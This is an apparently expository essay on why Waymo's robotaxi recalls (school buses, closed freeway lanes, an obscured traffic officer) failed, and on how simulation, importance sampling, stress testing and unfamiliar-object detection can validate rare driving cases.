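American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, describes how the company's cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. The cause was a regression in the software, which already had a feature to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and move the car past the bus to get it out of the way.

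Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and found the cause in October. It sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after validation that it described in the filing as successful, and decided on a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo did not explain in the filing why its tests before the August release had missed the problem. Engineers who were changing a prediction method may not have thought to retest school buses.

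The violations continued after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 since the start of the school year, at least five of them after 17 November, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. School Transportation News reported a total of 24 by mid-January. At least ten therefore came in the two months after the update, which included the winter holidays, compared with at most 14 in the roughly three months before it. These numbers are small, but they don't show a drop in the rate.

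In November the district had asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours, but Waymo refused, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In December the company collected data on the district's buses, and it told FOX 7 Austin, in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that the work covered different light patterns and conditions. This was a good way to get staged examples with real buses, but Waymo did it after releasing the correction, when it could have used the data to validate the correction beforehand. A district police official, Pickford, told the Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet passes many more buses than any one driver does. But because the cars share software, Waymo could have treated each ticket as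 information about all of them.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the recall had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The update may have helped even though most of the violations came after it. For example, if NHTSA had counted violations over two school months before the update and six after it, 75% would have come after the update at an unchanged rate, and 60% at half that rate.

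Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations may partly reflect that school buses hardly run in summer and that violations are cited only if somebody records them. But Waymo's cars received 12 citations in less than two months in autumn 2025, so several school months without any would be fairly good evidence that later changes helped.

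### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo made two rounds of changes to its freeway operations in 2026, and its cars entered closed lanes again after each. The spring events in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also filed by Waymo, and the autumn counts come from AutoSpies's account of a later filing.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
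| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix (six events) | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | |
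| 9 November | Three more incidents | California's ban on 11 November |

Waymo attributed the May events to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, change the cars' priorities, and slow a car when it detected that it might be in such a zone. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures. It finished updating the cars on 29 June. According to the filing, it began returning to freeways on 25 June, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the restart in July.

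On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles found an imminent hazard despite the corrective actions and restrictions already in place. The department's freeway ban also covers driverless testing. Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely before the department lifts the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

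The June correction may not have covered the incident with the patrol cars. According to Waymo's filing, the new software improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. But patrol cars can slow traffic on an open freeway, with no cones or signs to detect. A test set that held out entire types of road closure might have included such a case.

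### An officer the car could no longer see

Waymo's third problem began with a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies's summary of the recall filing, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

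The car had recognised the officer and obeyed, so more pictures of police officers would probably not have prevented this. It needed to keep treating the instruction as valid after losing sight of the officer. Training and test clips therefore have to be long enough to include the signal, the interruption and the decision. A clip that starts ten seconds before the decision, as those in nuReasoning do, could leave out the signal if the car had been waiting longer.

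Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November. The recall, filed on 19 November, covers 4,488 cars. It is too early to tell whether the fix will hold.

### Why fixes fail

One explanation is that the same visible failure can have several causes. Waymo said neither the flashing lights nor the stop sign was visible from its car in the first school-bus incident NHTSA investigated, in Atlanta. The recall concerned cars that had stopped and then left too early. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a car in Austin stopped correctly on 12 January 2026 but passed the bus after a remote assistant wrongly answered that the bus's signals were not active. A correction could remove one of these causes and leave the other two.

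Alternatively, the engineers may have diagnosed the fault correctly but corrected it too narrowly. In Phoenix the cars missed signs on the ramps, and a month later in the Bay Area they drove between cones. Each correction may have worked only for situations close to the ones that prompted it. One would expect this if engineers tested mainly on variations of the recorded incidents, but Waymo has not published enough about its tests to confirm it.

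The school-bus and freeway filings also describe a conflict between two reasonable goals. Near a school bus, the cars were supposed to keep out of its way but also remain stopped for it, and on the freeway they were supposed to avoid other hazards but also keep out of closed lanes. Engineers can change which goal takes priority in the cases they know about, but a later change to prediction or perception may shift the priority in other cases, as the August 2025 release did. Such failures can return even after a correct repair, so engineers have to keep testing for them in every later release.

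A less worrying explanation is that the corrections work but the fleet keeps growing. Waymo's recall filings covered 3,067 cars in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026. With 46% more cars, the number of incidents would stay the same if the rate per car fell by about a third. Growth could therefore hide a modest improvement, but not a correction that removed most of the problem. Freeway mileage may have grown faster than the fleet, so this explanation is harder to rule out for the closed lanes.

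Waymo called its November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. This is partly fair, since a company that recalls its software is at least recording its failures and acting on them. The more serious criticism is that Waymo does not always keep its cars out of situations they handle badly until it has shown that a correction works. It took its cars off the freeways in May while it looked for the cause, but kept them driving past school buses while it was still collecting data on the buses' lights.

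A failed correction for costumed pedestrians might go unnoticed. Austin's school buses run every school day with cameras that film passing cars, and Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suspects that many more violations happen where buses have no cameras. No similar cameras film robotaxis passing trick-or-treaters, and engineers who release a correction in November have to wait almost a year for the next Halloween.

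## Testing rare cases in simulation

If engineers correct a costume-related problem in November, they can test the correction in simulation that month instead of waiting for the next Halloween. A simulator can place a child in painted cardboard boxes in front of the car at dusk or in fog, as often as the engineers like, and no real child is at risk if the car fails to brake.

Engineers use simulation for two purposes in validation, and a simulator can be good for one and poor for the other. The first is to create scenes that nobody has recorded, either to train the car or to test whether it can handle them. The second is to estimate how often the car would fail on real roads. If the car hits a simulated child, engineers know that it can fail, at least in the simulator. To estimate a failure rate, they also need to know how often cars encounter such a child on real roads.

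### Replaying, rebuilding and generating scenes

The simplest way to create a scene is to replay the log of a real drive with something changed. The log contains the position and speed of each road user the car detected, so an engineer can move a child from the kerb into the road just before the car arrives. The simulator then runs the car's planner on the altered list of objects. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the recorded car behind would drive through it, so many simulators make other vehicles react according to simple rules.

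In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) built such logs from dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 US cities. They used Google Street View images of the same streets to work out distances, then located cones, barriers and vehicles in three dimensions. They checked each log by replaying the human driver's path through it. The drivers had completed their routes without incident, so a low score for that path probably meant an error in the reconstruction. Of 4,244 scenes, 2,201 passed. On these, the best planner scored 57.5 out of 100, and the best purely learned planner scored 32.7. The planners often failed to make the lane changes that the roadworks required.

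Ghosh and colleagues gave the planners the positions of all the objects. A test like this can show whether a car would brake for a child it has detected, but not whether it would detect a child dressed in boxes. To test perception, a simulator has to produce sensor data. Older simulators draw the scene with video-game graphics. According to *SimScale* (2025), these differ greatly from real sensor data, which limits how well planners trained on them work on the road.

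Scene reconstruction starts from real recordings instead. In a method called Gaussian splatting, a program fills a virtual space with many small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. It adjusts their positions, sizes and colours until images rendered from the original camera positions match the recorded ones. If the program models moving objects separately from the background, engineers can then move a pedestrian or drive the virtual car along a different path. The rendered images can be very realistic close to the original route. But if the car recorded only the front of a costume, the program has no data on the back.

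A generative world model can produce scenes that the cameras never recorded. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on about 40,000 ten-second driving clips. The network learned to remove random noise added to each clip, using a map, the car's path, a description of the weather and, for each object, a three-dimensional box, a category, a picture and a written description. To generate a new scene, it starts from pure noise and removes it in four steps, guided by the map and objects the engineer has specified. It produces a short stretch of video and lidar data, then uses that as the starting point for the next stretch. If the car under test brakes, the simulator can update the car's path before the network generates the next stretch.

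At medium resolution, M4World generates 2.3 frames a second for six cameras and a lidar, using eight processors. The original recordings have ten frames a second, but M4World is fast enough for overnight testing. Cheng and colleagues leave for future work tests in which driving software responds to the generated scenes.

### A dinosaur suit and a truck full of trees

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced its own generative model, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the car's actions or the layout of the road and its users, or they can control the whole scene with a written prompt. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the data a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

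Waymo's published examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and "A pedestrian dressing up as a T-rex." Waymo gave no figures on how often its software detected the person, or on how closely the simulated lidar points match those from a real inflatable suit. A dinosaur suit may be one of the easier costumes to generate, since such suits are common in online videos and Waymo had filmed real ones in Arizona by 2019.

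The best published evidence that generated scenes can fix a rare perception failure comes from trucks carrying large trees. From behind, branches cover almost the whole vehicle, much as boxes cover a child. Cheng and colleagues had fewer than five clips of such trucks from hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They adapted M4World to these trucks by training a small set of added parameters on an equal mix of the rare clips and ordinary driving. They then generated 500 clips and added them to 50,000 real ones. A detector trained on the real clips alone found 1.0% of these trucks in the test set, while one trained on both real and generated clips found 69.7%. Adding the generated clips barely changed the score on ordinary objects, which went from 66.7% to 66.8%.

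The test set contained 99 labelled boxes around trucks, so the detector went from finding one to 69. Since such trucks are scarce in the recordings, the boxes probably show only a handful of different vehicles. If there were four, and results for the same truck had a correlation of 0.5, the 99 boxes would count as about eight independent ones under the earlier formula for costume recordings. The improvement is probably still too large to be due to chance, but the 69.7% is a rough estimate. A stronger test would use only trucks that appear in neither the detector's training data nor the generator's.

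The evidence is less encouraging for people. *BodyBridge* (2026) translates simulated pedestrians and cyclists into realistic images and compares detectors trained with such images to detectors trained only on real ones. All five of its main variants lost detection performance. Part of the reason may be that a walking person constantly changes shape, whereas a truck is rigid.

Engineers also have to check that a generated clip shows what they specified, such as a child wearing cardboard boxes, before counting it as a test of that case. When a vision-language model compared objects generated by M4World with the pictures that specified them, it classified 62.7% as the same object, compared with 87.0% in real footage.

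### Making rare cases common, then correcting for it

Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 10,000 involves a costume, and the car mishandles 2% of those. Costumes then cause two failures per million encounters. A simulator that reproduced real traffic exactly would need about five million encounters to produce ten of these failures. Importance sampling needs far fewer, because the simulator produces dangerous cases more often than they really occur and the validator gives each one less weight.

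Let P(*x*) be the probability of encounter *x* on real roads, and let F(*x*) be 1 if the car fails in that encounter and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is

p = Σ P(*x*) · F(*x*)

Now let the simulator draw encounters from a different distribution, q(*x*). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(*x*) · [P(*x*) / q(*x*)] · F(*x*)

This is the average value of F(*x*) · P(*x*) / q(*x*) over encounters drawn from q. A validator who simulates *n* encounters can therefore estimate the real failure rate as

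p ≈ (1 / n) Σ F(*x*_i) · w(*x*_i), where w(*x*_i) = P(*x*_i) / q(*x*_i)

Suppose the validator simulates 1,000 encounters and puts a costume in half of them. Each costumed encounter gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the car fails in ten of these 500 encounters, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or two failures per million encounters. The random error is about 30%, the same as for ten failures in five million unweighted encounters.

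The 500 encounters without costumes show much less. Each has a weight of about two, so one failure among them would have added 0.002 to the estimate, a thousand times as much as all ten costume failures combined. The figure of two per million therefore covers only failures involving costumed pedestrians, and the validator needs other evidence about ordinary pedestrians.

The same 1,000 runs can also give an estimate for Halloween. If one encounter in ten that evening involves a costume, the weight of each costumed encounter rises to 0.2 and the estimate rises to 2,000 failures per million encounters. This assumes that the simulated mix of costumes and conditions match those of that evening.

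If a simulator draws some kind of encounter much less often than it really occurs, a single failure of that kind would have an enormous weight and can distort the estimated failure rate. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, describes a remedy called a defensive mixture in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The tester draws some cases from the region where failures seem likely and the rest from normal operation. If half come from normal operation, no weight can exceed two. DNV adds that the result still depends on how well the simulator matches the real system and on whether P describes real conditions.

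### Searching for failures

Engineers have to know which cases are dangerous before they can simulate them more often. Adaptive stress testing searches for these cases automatically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) presents it as a method for finding the most likely path to a failure and demonstrates it on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph.

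At each moment, their search program chooses six numbers for every pedestrian. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration, and the other four add errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The simulator moves everyone forward and returns a score:

- A step that ends in a collision costs nothing.
- A run that ends without a collision costs 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
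- Each earlier step costs log(1 + M) points, where M measures how far the chosen numbers are from typical behaviour.

The distance penalty helps the program get closer to a collision from one run to the next. The penalty for unusual behaviour pushes it towards plausible collisions, rather than ones in which a pedestrian suddenly sprints at the car.

The simulated car ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, and the program found collisions that resulted from this weakness. Koren and colleagues deliberately used an unsafe driving model, so the experiment shows that the search works but not that real cars share the fault. In their tests, a neural network trained by trial and error (deep reinforcement learning) found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer simulation steps.

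Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, reported that the original method tends to find collisions no car could avoid and keeps finding the same types, and that changing the score helped. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes later versions that reward the search for finding improper actions by the car and failures that differ from earlier ones. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed the need to run a separate search for each starting position.

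*Adaptive Stress Testing* includes a differential version, which searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. This may be the most useful extension for engineers who have just retrained a model. They could use it to look for situations that the old software handled and the new software does not, instead of relying only on existing recordings.

### Dense reinforcement learning

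Adaptive stress testing finds failures but does not estimate how often they occur. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) combines a learned search with importance sampling. In the simulator, the vehicles around the car under test drive like ordinary human traffic most of the time. At selected moments, one of them may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability learned by a neural network. The method then weights each crash by P(*x*) / q(*x*) to correct for how much more likely the network made it.

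Feng and colleagues trained such a network despite the curse of rarity by deleting moments that could not soon lead to a crash and joining up the rest. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the same problem without the deletions made no progress.

In training the network, Feng and colleagues penalised each crash by roughly its squared weight, because the random error of an importance-sampling estimate depends on the squared weights of the crashes. This penalty teaches the surrounding vehicles to cause the crashes that are most likely in real traffic. If the network were trained to cause as many crashes as possible, a few crashes with very large weights would make the estimate unreliable.

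On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in six million 400-metre tests in normal traffic and once in about 310 in the learned environment. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 190 million tests in normal traffic and 91,000 in the learned environment, roughly 2,100 times fewer. This reduction was smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because some crashes had much larger weights than others. At a simulated German roundabout, the learned environment required about 2,400 times fewer tests. Across all experiments, Feng and colleagues report reductions by factors of 1,000 to 100,000.

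They also tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan, surrounded by simulated vehicles. The car's sensors could not detect these vehicles, so the trials mainly tested its driving decisions. Later work has kept the approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to create adaptive test environments, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites it as a way to actively expose failures.

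The method is unbiased in the sense that it gives the same average result as simulating normal traffic for much longer. If the model of normal traffic contains no trick-or-treaters, both methods will estimate that trick-or-treaters add nothing to the crash rate.

### A costume that is too easy or too hard

A simulated costume can make a detector seem more or less reliable than it is on the road. The generator may give a child dressed in cardboard boxes unusually clear legs, so that the detector finds a child it would miss on the road, or it may give the painted cardboard an artificial texture that confuses the detector only in the simulator. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm. False confidence is more dangerous, but false alarms also do harm if engineers spend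 months correcting faults that exist only in the simulator.

Some differences between simulated and real sensor data are predictable. M4World's lidar output contains distances but not how strongly each surface reflects, and black cloth and foil affect real lidar mainly through their reflections. Cheng and colleagues found that a standard technique for making generated images follow their instructions systematically shifted the lidar distances, so they had to replace the technique. Waymo describes camera and lidar output from its world model but does not mention radar, the sensor that cardboard probably affects least.

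A team can measure the gap by testing detectors on real and simulated versions of the same scene. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, recreated real drives in two districts of South Korea inside a detailed virtual copy of the streets. They then ran three detectors trained on real images on both versions. On the simulator's images, the detectors scored only 48% to 58% of what they scored on the real ones. After a generative model made the simulated images more realistic, this rose to 59% to 69%. Part of the loss came from small errors in where the simulator placed the vehicles, rather than from how they looked.

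But a detector trained only on the realistic versions reached 90% of the score of one trained on the real images when Lim and colleagues tested both on real roads. So simulated images can be good enough to train a detector and still be a poor test of one. The generated clips of tree-hauling trucks also clearly helped in training, but nobody has shown that a detector fails on generated trucks when it would fail on real ones.

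Lim and colleagues scored only cars, buses and trucks. To check simulated costumes, a team could film people in real costumes on a closed track, recreate each scene in the simulator and run the same detector on both. They should compare the results scene by scene, because the detector can have the same miss rate on both sets but miss different scenes. Suppose it misses the person in ten of 100 real scenes and in ten of the simulated copies. If only two of these scenes are the same, the simulation failed to predict eight real misses and predicted eight that didn't happen.

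The team should also record some of the scenes with a second set of real sensors. *DriveE2E* (2025) notes that detectors also lose accuracy between real data sets whose vehicles and sensors differ. Without this comparison, the team might blame the simulator for a loss that a change of real sensors would also cause.

Teams can also compare how the car drives in simulation and on the road. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) ran the same onboard software on real drives and on virtual copies of them, and measured how far the car's path drifted. The path drifted only slightly more when the software detected the simulated vehicles itself than when it was given the real detections. The 50 clips showed ordinary following and cutting-in, so a team would have to repeat the comparison with costumed pedestrians.

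Such checks are still incomplete in much of the research. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported more than one family of measures, such as both sensor accuracy and driving behaviour. Even those studies do not necessarily show which differences would change a test's result.

Any gap between failure rates in simulation and in reality throws off the overall estimate by the same factor. If the car mishandles 2% of simulated costumed pedestrians but 10% of real ones, an estimate of two failures per million encounters should have been ten. Running more simulations would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

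### Gaps that the generator shares with the car

A generator may be least reliable for the people the car fails to detect. Cheng and colleagues used perception models to choose clips with many road users and to supply the position and category of each object. If those models miss a child dressed in boxes, the child has no label, and the generator gets no example linking a description of such a child to an image of one. If they label the child as a bin, the generator may learn to include human features, such as feet, when it generates bins. Cheng and colleagues found that training on general driving data alone did not guarantee reliable control over rare objects.

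Waymo's use of Genie 3 should reduce this problem for camera images, because Genie 3 learned from videos that Waymo's cars didn't record. It may help less with lidar, because online videos contain no lidar data. The model has to predict the lidar returns from an unfamiliar costume using what it learned from Waymo's own sensors.

To look for shared gaps, engineers can collect real recordings of costumed people whom the car missed, keep those recordings out of the generator's training data, and ask the generator for similar scenes. If the car detects nearly everyone in the generated scenes, the generator is probably producing people who look too much like the ones in the training data. Engineers should also count the distinct costumes in the generated clips.

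### Variations outside the search

A search program can only vary what its designers let it vary. In the crosswalk experiment, the program could make a pedestrian accelerate or add measurement errors, but it could not change the pedestrian's clothing or put the pedestrian in a box, so it could not find failures that depend on either. Feng and colleagues varied the manoeuvres of other vehicles, so their results don't cover costumes or an officer's hand signals.

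Adding a costume setting would help only with the costumes on its list. A world model controlled by written prompts allows far more variety, but a person or another program still has to write the prompts. Each new setting also makes the search harder, because the combinations multiply and importance sampling needs a realistic probability for each one it uses.

A simple way for a validator to check the search is to take surprises from the fleet's records that the designers did not use to build it, and try to recreate each one with the search's settings. To recreate Waymo's May 2026 collision, for example, the settings would have to include an officer directing traffic, a vehicle that briefly hides the officer, and a car that has to remember the officer's signal. If the settings can recreate only 25 of 40 past surprises, a search that finds no failures provides no evidence about situations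 like the other 15.

### Scores that hide added threats

Even a realistic simulation can give misleading results if the scoring method is poor. Many tests score only a few events, such as collisions and red-light violations. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a planner can accelerate when it should yield and still get a good score, because simulated road users often yield to it. They propose FluidTest, an evaluation method that compares the planner's intended path with the path an expert driver took in the same scene. People and AI models then judge whether the difference adds a threat, using 32 types of unsafe behaviour based on California's driver handbook.

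Sun and colleagues applied it to 151 rare scenes from WOD-E2E, Waymo's long-tail data set. They tested two published planners, Poutine (which they reimplemented) and RAP, along with their own, VMA. The average distance in the table is the usual measure of how closely a planner follows the expert over five seconds.

| Planner | Average distance from expert's path | Scenes with any added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
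|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine followed the expert most closely but added threats most often. Average distance from the expert's path is the same whether a planner passes a child half a metre further away than the expert did or half a metre closer. Of the paths that WOD-E2E's human raters scored highest, 40% still added a threat. In one scene with a perfect score, the expert yielded to a cyclist and the planner did not.

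These percentages are not crash rates, because Sun and colleagues chose difficult scenes and asked annotators to mark even possible future risks. About half of Poutine's added threats concerned the quality of its driving rather than collisions, right of way or lane use. The judgements also depend on the annotators' training, since three of the researchers agreed fairly well but two other annotators were less consistent. Poutine also ranks last in the collision column, which is less sensitive to these choices than the overall figure.

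A new version of the software could therefore follow the expert's path more closely in 990 simulated scenes, cut in front of a child dressed in boxes in the other ten, and still get a better average.

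## Recognising the unfamiliar while driving and asking for help

A robotaxi will eventually encounter a costume that nobody recorded, staged or simulated. Some of its defences do not require anyone to have anticipated that costume. The car can detect a solid object ahead without identifying it, or detect that its own classification is unreliable. It can then slow down, stop, or use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers its queries or proposes actions.

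### Something solid ahead

Class-agnostic obstacle detection means detecting that something solid is in the way without deciding what it is. The basic method with lidar is to estimate the surface of the road, discard the points on it, and group the remaining points that are close together. Any group that is large enough counts as an obstacle. A costume of painted cardboard boxes that hides a child's knees makes little difference to this method, because cardboard reflects the laser about as well as a coat does.

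Many systems store the result in an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the car into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. A laser pulse that passes through a cell lowers the probability, and a reflection from inside the cell raises it. One stray reflection from a raindrop therefore has little effect, while repeated reflections from a child standing still soon make it almost certain that several cells are occupied. A car without lidar can estimate depth from two cameras, or use a network that predicts from images which cells are occupied. The network learns from recorded scenes, so using it brings back some of the dependence on training data.

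Suppose a lidar takes a measurement every 0.2 degrees, horizontally and vertically. A box costume 60 cm wide and 1.2 m tall would return about 24 points at 50 metres and about six at 100 metres. Those are plenty of points for a car at 25 mph, which can stop in about 15 metres if it reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The method is worse at detecting low objects because the rows of points are 17 cm apart at 50 metres, so a plank 10 cm high could lie between two of them.

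When the car cannot classify an object, it mainly loses the ability to predict how the object will move. It can still track an object that is already moving and project its path, which would have helped in Tempe. An object standing still at the kerb is harder to predict. The car in the example needs 2.1 seconds to stop, and a child running at 3 metres per second covers more than six metres in that time. To be safe against every unknown object, the car would have to slow for anything within six metres of its path, including bins, hydrants and parked scooters. Uber's software in 2018 took the opposite approach and treated unknown objects as stationary.

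A reasonable compromise is to assume that anything that has moved by itself may move again. This rule covers a child who walked up to the kerb in view of the car's sensors, but not one who was already standing there when the car turned the corner.

An object's type also affects whether the car should brake. Driving over an empty carton does little harm, and braking hard for one in fast traffic may cause a crash, but a similar carton may have a child inside. If the software doesn't recognise the child, it also won't apply any extra caution it reserves for children. Class-agnostic detection can therefore stop a car from hitting a costumed child already in the road, but it gives the car little reason to slow down before the child enters the road.

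### Measuring how unfamiliar something is

Out-of-distribution detection scores each object, or each part of an image, by how much it differs from the training data. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. For example, the software might flag any object whose most likely class has a probability below 60%. This method misses many unfamiliar objects, such as the boxes in the earlier example, which the software classified as a vehicle with 93% confidence.

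A second approach measures distance from the training examples inside the network:

D(*x*) = min_c √[ (f(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(*x*) − μ_c) ]

Here f(*x*) is the list of numbers that the network computes for object *x* just before it assigns a class, μ_c is the average of those lists over the training examples of class *c*, and Σ describes how much the numbers usually vary, separately and together. D is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Suppose one number typically varies by 2 among pedestrians and another by 0.5, independently of each other. An object that differs from the average pedestrian by 2 on the first number is one unit away, which is ordinary, but the same difference on the second number puts it four units away, which is very unusual.

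This fails if the network computes similar numbers for the child and for a bin. The network learned to compute numbers that separate the known classes, so they may leave out details that would distinguish the child from a bin, such as a pair of shoes under the lowest box.

Developers can also train several models from different random starting points and look for disagreement. The models tend to agree where the training data were plentiful and to differ elsewhere. If five models give the child in boxes a 90%, 20%, 70%, 10% and 60% chance of being a pedestrian, the spread suggests that the object is unfamiliar, even though one model's estimate was 90%. Running five models takes about five times the computing power, and all five can still make the same mistake.

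Another way to detect unfamiliar objects is to measure reconstruction error. A network compresses each image into a small set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. If it was trained only on ordinary streets, it should rebuild the street well and the costume badly, so the two images should differ most where something is unfamiliar. In practice, such networks rebuild some unfamiliar objects quite well, and they rebuild leaves and fences badly, which are familiar but full of fine detail.

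None of these scores helps much with the road worker holding a stop sign, because every object in that scene is familiar.

### Road-anomaly benchmarks

Researchers compare these methods on street images in which people have marked the unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel. *Lost and Found* (2016) contains footage of small obstacles, such as lost cargo, on real roads. *Fishyscapes* (2019) includes part of that set and adds images with objects pasted in by computer. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has one set with unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene and another with obstacles on the road ahead.

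One common measure, average precision, summarises how many of the flagged pixels belong to unfamiliar objects as the threshold varies, with 100% being perfect. Another is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In 2021, using plain classifier confidence on the first *SegmentMeIfYouCan* set gave an average precision of 28%, and catching 95% of the unfamiliar pixels meant also flagging 72% of the ordinary ones. By 2024 the leading methods had passed 90% average precision, and the best methods of 2026 may well have improved on that.

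High scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that a method would flag a pedestrian in costume. The benchmarks count an object as unfamiliar if it belongs to none of the classes in Cityscapes, the street data set used to train most of the tested models. "Person" is one of those classes, so a child dressed in boxes would not count as an anomaly, and a method could get a perfect score without ever flagging a costumed pedestrian.

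The sets are also too small to show how often a method gives a false alarm. The first *SegmentMeIfYouCan* set has 100 test images. Even if a method gave no false alarms on 100 ordinary images, the bound used earlier for crash records would allow false alarms on up to 3% of images (3 / 100). At ten images a second, that would be one false alarm about every three seconds.

### The cost of false alarms

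At 10 frames a second, the rate used earlier of one false alarm per 10,000 frames means one about every 17 minutes. If the car brakes each time, passengers will feel phantom braking three or four times an hour, and the drivers behind will have to react to it.

Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, which takes 200,000 hours if the cars average 20 mph. At 3.6 false alarms an hour, the fleet would have 720,000 a week. In the earlier invented example, a child in costume stepped into a car's path once every 10 million miles. For this fleet, that would be once every two and a half weeks, or once for every 1.8 million false alarms.

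A large company could afford to send every alarm to a remote helper. At 30 seconds each, 720,000 alarms would take 6,000 hours, or a week's work for 150 people. But the company's passengers would still have their cars stop unnecessarily every 17 minutes.

Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring an alarm to last for several frames. However, errors in successive frames are correlated, because the shadow that caused the first one is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame, 81% will last for three frames, whereas almost none would if the errors were independent. A three-frame rule also delays the response to a real child by two frames, during which a car at 40 mph travels 3.6 metres. Requiring a second sensor to agree usually works better, since a shadow that causes a false alarm in the camera produces no lidar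 points.

Remaining false alarms are less disruptive if the car slows slightly on weak evidence and brakes hard only on strong evidence. Slowing from 25 to 20 mph shortens the stopping distance in the earlier example from about 14.5 to 10 metres and adds about a second over a 50-metre stretch.

False alarms are also much easier to measure than misses, because they can be counted during ordinary driving. A developer who wants to show that the rate is below one per million frames needs about three million frames without a false alarm, or 83 hours of driving. Showing that the car rarely misses unfamiliar pedestrians requires encounters with them, which are rare in ordinary driving. Engineers therefore see complaints about phantom braking every day but hardly ever see a miss, which pushes them towards higher thresholds.

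### Models that describe the scene first

A detector can flag the child in boxes as unfamiliar without indicating how the car should respond. A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, might describe "a child in a cardboard costume about to cross" and recommend slowing down. These models are trained on far more varied images than any car company has recorded, so they are more likely to recognise the costume.

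*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving system built around this idea. A large vision-language model running in the cloud receives the car's recent motion and images from all around it. The model writes one text about the hazards, such as hidden areas and uncommon objects, and another with a risk level, a recommended manoeuvre and the reasons for it. A smaller model converts both texts into lists of numbers and combines them with the camera images and the car's motion to produce a path. Tang and colleagues report consistent improvements over recent methods on WOD-E2E, Waymo's long-tail data set.

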